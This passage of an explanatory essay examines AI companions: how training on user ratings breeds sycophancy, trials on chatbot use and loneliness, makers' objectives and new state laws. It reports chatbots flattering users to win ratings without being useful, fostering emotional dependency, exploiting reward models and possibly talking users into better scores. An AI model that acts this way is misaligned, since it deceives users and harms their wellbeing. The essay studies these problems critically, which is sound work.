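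A purchase that didn't meet the customer's requirement scored −1 for usefulness, and buying nothing scored 0, so the first chatbot's users would have done better, on average, buying nothing. The two chatbots would have scored about the same in an A/B test based on immediate ratings.

This is strong evidence for asking users later, but shopping is an easy case because the buyer finds out whether a television has the required resolution. If an AI companion persuades someone that his brother resents him, he may never learn the truth, and a simulation would have to guess what the brother thinks.

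### Asking someone else

A developer could instead ask people with no stake in the conversation to judge replies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, compared three collections of human judgements. In Chatbot Arena, users vote on replies on an open website. In HH-RLHF, a collection from Anthropic, paid workers judged replies as if they had written the requests. For Community Alignment, annotators in five countries judged replies in an effort to capture diverse values. A language model scored how agreeable each reply was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

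The table shows how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

| User's claim | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

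Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement most strongly when the user was wrong about morals or relationships, where flattery from a companion could do harm. The paid raters showed much less of this preference, and the annotators for Community Alignment slightly preferred disagreement. These differences support using outside raters, but the three collections also differ in their replies, claims and rater instructions. A better test would have users and outsiders judge the same replies.

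AI judges aren't swayed by vanity as human raters can be, but their grades depend on their instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote grading rules around values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favour flattery. They trained a small model on rules that either emphasized or played down each value. After 1,000 training steps, emphasizing the values had raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. Emphasizing randomly chosen values raised it in some cases and lowered it in others. A developer who tells an AI judge to reward supportive replies may therefore get more flattery, even if no users asked for it.

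Developers could also subtract points for agreement, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* describes as fairly straightforward if they can detect agreement reliably. But penalizing all agreement would also encourage a companion to argue with users who are right. To penalize only unwarranted agreement, developers need to know whether the user's claim is true, and they usually don't know this when the claim is about a quarrel between two friends.

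None of these fixes to the ratings addresses flattery that arises after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, putting a description of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. AI companions rely on memory of their users, so a model that passes a test without any user history may still flatter people who have used it for months.

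### What ratings get right

Ratings still give a developer information that can't easily be found elsewhere. The user knows whether the recipe worked or the explanation made sense, and her rating takes almost no effort to collect. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and user feedback was among the signals it was monitoring when it recognized the April problem. Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, since people reasonably like a chatbot to agree when they are right.

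Liang and colleagues found that immediate satisfaction ratings can stop indicating usefulness when a chatbot is trained on them. Among people who used the chatbot trained on later ratings, immediate satisfaction was clearly correlated with how useful the purchase was. Among those who used the one trained on immediate ratings, there was no significant correlation. Both groups were the same kind of shopper and answered the same question, but the second chatbot had learned to get good ratings without being useful.

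Setting aside some users' ratings for testing would not be enough, because flattery that works on the users in the training data will probably work on the others too. The developer also needs a measure that flattery is less likely to distort, such as a question asked after the user has seen the consequences, or a judgement from someone the chatbot wasn't flattering. Thumbs-down clicks can help the developer find conversations worth examining, but examining only those would miss users who came away with a false belief and a good opinion of the chatbot.

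## Trials of AI companions and the objectives their makers state

A chatbot can raise its ratings with flattery more easily than it can change how lonely its users are a month later. Several research teams have measured loneliness and other outcomes that change slowly in randomized trials. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such trial, which OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab.

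### The OpenAI and MIT trial

The researchers asked American adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and paid them $100 for finishing. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also randomly assigned the type of conversation. Some people could discuss anything, some got a daily personal prompt, such as what they were most grateful for, and others got an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

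Participants answered questions about loneliness (scored 1 to 4), socializing with friends and family (0 to 5), emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) and problematic use (1 to 5). Dependence meant needing the chatbot and feeling distressed when apart from it. Problematic use meant compulsive use that interfered with the rest of life. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study, so the results describe people willing to talk to a chatbot nearly every day.

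| Difference in points | Loneliness | Dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics instead of open-ended ones | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| One SD more time per day | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

The first three rows compare randomized groups, and the last reports a correlation. The differences in loneliness are tiny. Scores had an SD of 0.77 at the start, so a difference of 0.04 points is about 0.05 SD.

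Even the randomized comparisons need careful interpretation, because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for how long people chatted, which the voice affected. People with the engaging voice chatted for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. Adjusting for time removes any effect the voice has by keeping people talking. If the extra 1.8 minutes equalled one SD of daily use and increased loneliness at the rate in the last row, the engaging voice's total effect on loneliness would be −0.03 + 0.03 = 0.

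The p-values also look too small, possibly because the analysis treated each person's weekly answers as if they came from different people. For the neutral voice's effect on loneliness, p = 0.005, which implies a standard error of about 0.014 points. With about 327 people per mode, and first and last scores correlated at about 0.9, a standard error much below 0.026 would be surprising. With a standard error of 0.026, the difference would be well within chance. The trial is therefore weak evidence that voice or topic mattered.

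The last row attracted the most concern because people who chatted longer ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable (−0.05 points). But they chose how long to chat, so this correlation is as unreliable as evidence of cause as the ones between Facebook use and mood.

Everyone in the trial used a chatbot. Average loneliness and socializing each fell by 0.02 points, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both declines.

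### Relief after a conversation

The evidence for short-term relief from loneliness is stronger. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues, 2024) measured loneliness before and after a single conversation with a companion and, in a separate study, over a longer period. A later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), reports that the relief also appeared over a week. The relief was greater than that from watching YouTube or journaling, and comparable to that from talking to a human stranger.

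To find out why the companion relieved loneliness, De Freitas and colleagues compared it with an assistant that showed no empathy and a simpler chatbot that could only do basic tasks. The review attributes the relief to "feeling heard". In another study, the researchers asked about loneliness only afterwards, rather than both before and after, which reduces the demand effect but doesn't remove it.

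The review also describes a six-week trial that, unlike the OpenAI and MIT trial, included a group without a companion app. College students assigned a wellness companion reported better emotional and general wellbeing than that group. This is encouraging, but the students with the app knew they had been given something meant to help them. An app designed to improve wellbeing may also work differently from one designed to play a romantic partner.

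### When liking falls and attachment grows

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of an AI model's friendliness in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They found a direction in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, that controlled how "relationship-seeking" its replies were. By adding or subtracting this direction, called a steering vector, they could set the model anywhere from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm, with humour, claimed feelings and stories about itself).

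The study randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings and to either emotional topics or British politics. Participants talked to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the warm settings with the cold ones.

| Outcome | Effect of the warm settings |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was (0–100) | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was (0–100) | +0.2 |
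| Mood right after a conversation (0–100) | +2.5 |
| Sadness when conversations ended (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after a month (SD) | 0.00 |
| Social health after a month (SD) | +0.04 |

Neither health result was statistically significant. The interval for emotional health runs from −0.05 to +0.05 SD, so warmth is unlikely to produce a sizeable benefit or harm over four weeks.

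Engagement was 11 points higher with the warm settings than with the cold ones in the first conversation, but 4 points higher in the twentieth, as people tired of the warm model and got used to the cold one. Participants' sadness at parting from the model grew over the same weeks, most steeply in the last week, when they were about to lose access. At the end, 44% chose to say goodbye to the model, which was optional.

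Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they regard as a sign of dependency. That share means little by itself, because random variation in people's answers would produce the pattern in some of them anyway. The comparison between randomized settings is more informative. For every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, one more showed the pattern. This evidence is modest, since it comes from a one-sided test with p = 0.025.

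Engagement and attachment peaked at a warmth setting of about +0.5, and people liked the warmest version less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at about +0.28 and that models were getting warmer each year. A developer who kept raising the warmth as long as ratings improved would therefore reach the setting that produced the most attachment.

People who talked about emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (−0.06 SD). The emotional-topics group did about as well as a separate group who had talked to the model only once, while the politics group did better. The emotional conversations may therefore have had no benefit rather than caused harm, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to have one conversation or a month of them.

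### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) more directly compared people who use AI with people who have stopped. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and offered them $40 a week to stay off AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked for new ChatGPT conversations.

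Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group (p = 0.028). That group also reported seeing more people in person and having more social support. Mood, broader wellbeing and time spent working didn't change significantly.

About 84% of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3% of the conversations that researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that practical help from AI replaces small exchanges with other people. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues instead of using ChatGPT. If that is right, even a chatbot that doesn't act as a companion can reduce users' contact with friends.

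The result needs replication. People who have gone two weeks without AI may report being more sociable because they expect to be. About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, which had much less money at stake. An analysis that corrected for these dropouts gave similar results, but it couldn't correct for differences the researchers hadn't measured.

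Two weeks after the break, loneliness was still 0.16 SD lower than in the one-day group, but among participants who shared their usage records, ChatGPT use no longer differed significantly between the two groups. People may have kept up the habit of asking one another for help. The result might also have been different if the 29% who skipped this survey had answered it.

Heavier daily users did not benefit more from the break, which is a reason to doubt that minutes of use caused the loneliness in the OpenAI and MIT trial. People who had used ChatGPT for longer, measured by account age, did benefit more.

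None of these trials took away a companion that someone had relied on for years. The closest evidence is from a survey of Character.AI users. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 people and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because people had less contact with others. But the study did not randomly assign anyone to keep using the app, and people whose lives were getting worse may have relied on it more.

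### How good conversations can add up to nothing

A companion can make someone feel better every evening without making her better off after a month. The relief may simply be too brief. Suppose a woman talks to a companion once a day, and each conversation lowers her loneliness by one point on a 0–10 scale for an hour. She is awake for 112 hours a week, so her average loneliness falls by

7 × 1 / 112 = 0.06 points

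If scores have an SD of 2 points, that is 0.03 SD. Detecting it reliably would take about 16,000 people in each group, so a trial of ordinary size would probably show no effect, even though she felt a full point better after all 28 conversations.

Now suppose that, because she has already talked about her day, she stops phoning her sister on Sundays. If that call used to lower her loneliness by one point for 12 hours, the net change is

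(7 − 12) / 112 = −0.04 points

A user can become slightly lonelier on average and still feel better after every conversation with an AI companion. A survey given before and after each conversation would not record a phone call that no longer takes place.

Timing can also make the conversations seem more helpful than they are. People often open a companion app when they feel worst, and many would have felt somewhat better an hour later anyway. Scheduling the conversations, as in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, reduces this problem, but asking about mood whenever someone opens the app would not.

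### What makers say they optimize

Chai Research, which makes a companion app, has been the most open about optimizing engagement. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained a reward model on signals from users' conversations. The chatbot generated several possible replies, and the reward model rejected those it scored as less engaging. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%.

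These effects are far larger than any the trials above found for wellbeing, and a company can measure them within days. The paper's abstract treats longer conversations as a sign of a better chatbot, but they might also mean that people found it harder to stop.

OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for". It added reminders to ChatGPT to take breaks during long sessions. But it also said that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and that people who benefit will want to subscribe.

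Users coming back is a reasonable sign that an AI is useful for spreadsheet help, but a poor one for a companion, because people in Kirk and colleagues' trial became more attached without becoming healthier. In its statement, OpenAI describes how it judges the product, but not whether retention affects how it trains the model.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) defines unhealthy emotional reliance as signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment. At that rate, about 1.35 million of the 900 million people who used ChatGPT each week in February 2026 would show such possible signs.

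OpenAI wrote descriptions of good and bad replies to such users, trained the model to follow them, and added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. In these tests, language models grade replies to conversations that the company chose for their difficulty. According to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the share of acceptable replies rose from 50.7% for the August 2025 model to 97.6% for the October one.

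The test behind the 97.6% score measures what the model writes, not what happens to the user. OpenAI also used the same descriptions in training and testing, so a mistake in them would affect both. Mental health experts found a smaller improvement, with 42% fewer undesirable replies than from the older GPT-4o, though the different comparison model may explain some of the gap. When experts rated the same replies in this and related areas, they agreed only 71 to 77% of the time. The score therefore shows that the model follows OpenAI's standard closely, but not that experts would approve of 97.6% of its replies.

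Anthropic relies more on a description of good judgement. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe how the company wants its model Claude to behave, and say the document plays a crucial role in training. They want Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing, and to avoid flattery and encouraging engagement or reliance that isn't in the user's interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

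These passages set no wellbeing score, so the model has no number to inflate, and outsiders have none they could use to judge whether it succeeds. Askell and colleagues concede that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution. They also want people to leave conversations feeling better off, a kind of short-term benefit that faded in Kirk and colleagues' trial. The constitution's emphasis on long-term flourishing is meant to guard against that, but checking whether it does would take a trial lasting months.

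| Maker | What it aims for or measures | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Chai Research | Engaging replies and longer conversations | Target for the reward model that selects replies |
| OpenAI | Whether users accomplish what they came for, and whether they return | Measures of the product's success |
| OpenAI | Replies that don't encourage unhealthy reliance | Limit that the company trains the model to respect |
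| OpenAI | Score on difficult conversations about reliance | Test before release |
| Anthropic | Users' long-term flourishing, without flattery or unwanted reliance | Target and limits for training, described in words |

### What California and New York require

Laws on AI companions mostly require makers to prevent particular harms, and only some require them to publish anything. *CA SB243*, which the California Legislature passed in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year from 1 July 2027. The office will post data from the reports online. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the law covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations, with several exemptions.

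The reports must include how many times the operator referred users to crisis services, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. Operators must also publish their safety protocols. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to an AI and should consider a break.

A count of referrals is hard to interpret. Suppose two apps each have 1,000 users in crisis. If one detects 60% of them and the other detects 90%, they report 600 and 900 referrals, and the safer app looks worse because its count is higher. A regulator would also need to know how many people use each app and how many crises it misses.

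California added stricter rules for minors in September 2026. SB 1119 sets time limits, requires safety plans and makes operators alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI supported the bill. Legislation signed that month also requires developers to publish annual assessments of risks to children and undergo independent audits (Xinhua, 2026, *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots*).

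New York's newest law, signed by Governor Kathy Hochul on 28 October, bans 12 categories of unsafe chatbot features for users under 18 from 1 January 2027. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must offer several ways to check age, including one that doesn't need government identification, and delete the age data afterwards. Xinhua reports that the banned features include building emotional dependency, that penalties can reach $25,000, and that the state will set up a website for complaints. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that the attorney general could also seek damages or have a chatbot shut down.

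The ban on building dependency comes closest to what the trials measured. To enforce it, the state may need evidence about how a chatbot affects its users, and complaints will come mainly from families who have noticed a problem. A maker could test for dependency by asking young users how sad they feel when conversations end, as Kirk and colleagues asked adults. But the answers might be used against the maker in court, so it has the same reason not to ask as social media companies do.

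California's referral counts cover crises, which are much rarer than loneliness. The state's risk assessments and audits could cover more, but an audit of whether a company follows the law doesn't have to establish whether its users are better off.

### Three ways to use a wellbeing measure

A maker that wants to do better than the law requires still has to decide what to do with a wellbeing measure. Suppose it has three versions of a companion, with these invented results:

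| Version | Usefulness (0–100) | Effect on wellbeing after a month (SD) | Heavily reliant users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very warm | 82 | +0.01 | 4% |
| Fairly warm | 78 | +0.02 | 2% |
| Businesslike | 74 | +0.04 | 1% |

If the maker maximizes wellbeing, it will choose the businesslike version. If it maximizes usefulness but allows no more than 3% of users to become heavily reliant, it will choose the fairly warm one. If it trains for usefulness and only audits wellbeing, it will release the very warm version, because the audit finds no harm.

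**Maximizing a wellbeing score** is the only approach that rewards a companion for doing good. It also penalizes harms that nobody thought to list, provided they lower the score. It can allow for differences between people as well. For example, a housebound man may rely heavily on a companion and be much better off for it, but his case would count as a failure under a limit on reliance.

Wellbeing scores are hard to train on because they arrive late and contain little information. Participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial exchanged over 300,000 messages, or more than 300 each on average, but each person had only one loneliness score at the end. A training system would have to work out which messages had affected that score. The maker could train another model to predict the final score from a conversation, but the companion would then learn to exploit that model's mistakes. The companion could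 also talk users into reporting better scores.

Choosing between a few finished versions is more realistic, but one can easily score best by chance. Kirk and colleagues tested five settings with about 400 people each. If all five had the same true effect, the best-scoring one would typically look about 0.06 SD better than the average of the five, before adjusting for people's starting scores. That is as large as the measured gain from leaving Facebook in 2020. A maker that repeated this comparison every few months could report steady progress even if no version improved users' wellbeing.

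**Capping harms while optimizing usefulness** requires less agreement about what a good life is. Most people can agree that a companion shouldn't discourage someone from seeing friends, even if they disagree about how much warmth is healthy. Developers can also check a reply for such behaviour immediately. A firm cap prevents a reply's usefulness from making up for too much harm, which subtracting points for harm can allow.

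But a cap only works for harms that someone has defined and can detect. Zhao and colleagues' participants became less lonely when they gave up AI help that was mostly practical, and a rule about emotional reliance wouldn't flag practical replies such as recipes. Optimizing for usefulness could make that problem worse, since a better assistant gives people fewer reasons to ask one another for help.

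Rare harms are also hard to detect accurately. If 0.15% of users are heavily attached, and a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, about seven in eight flagged users will be false alarms. A companion that became distant with every flagged user would let down many people who weren't heavily attached. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off in its estimates.

Simple rules can have side effects too. Askell and colleagues worry that if Claude were trained to "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics", it would learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person it was talking to, and would then behave badly in other situations. This supports explaining the purpose of a limit during training, though it doesn't show that explanations are enough.

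The maker of an AI companion can help keep a wellbeing measure reliable by using it only for audits, not for training, as a social media platform could with a yearly deactivation trial. The maker could delay access for a random group of new users, or pay a random group of existing users to take a break, and compare their loneliness with everyone else's. These audits could use long questionnaires that would be too slow and expensive for training.

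An audit can't tell developers which replies to change, however, and users may spend months with a harmful version before the results come in. It also has to affect decisions to be worth doing, and then some of the pressure returns. Suppose an audit detects a harmful version 80% of the time, and the company keeps submitting new versions until one passes. If it submits five that are equally harmful, the chance that at least one gets through is

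1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

The company could reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts or requiring a second audit with new participants. An outside auditor could keep some of the questions secret. In the invented example, though, even a perfect audit would approve the very warm version, because the audit tests only whether users are worse off than they would be without a companion. To prefer the businesslike version, the maker would have to compare the versions with each other and accept a lower usefulness rating for a gain of 0.03 SD. Detecting a gain that small takes about 17,000 people per group.
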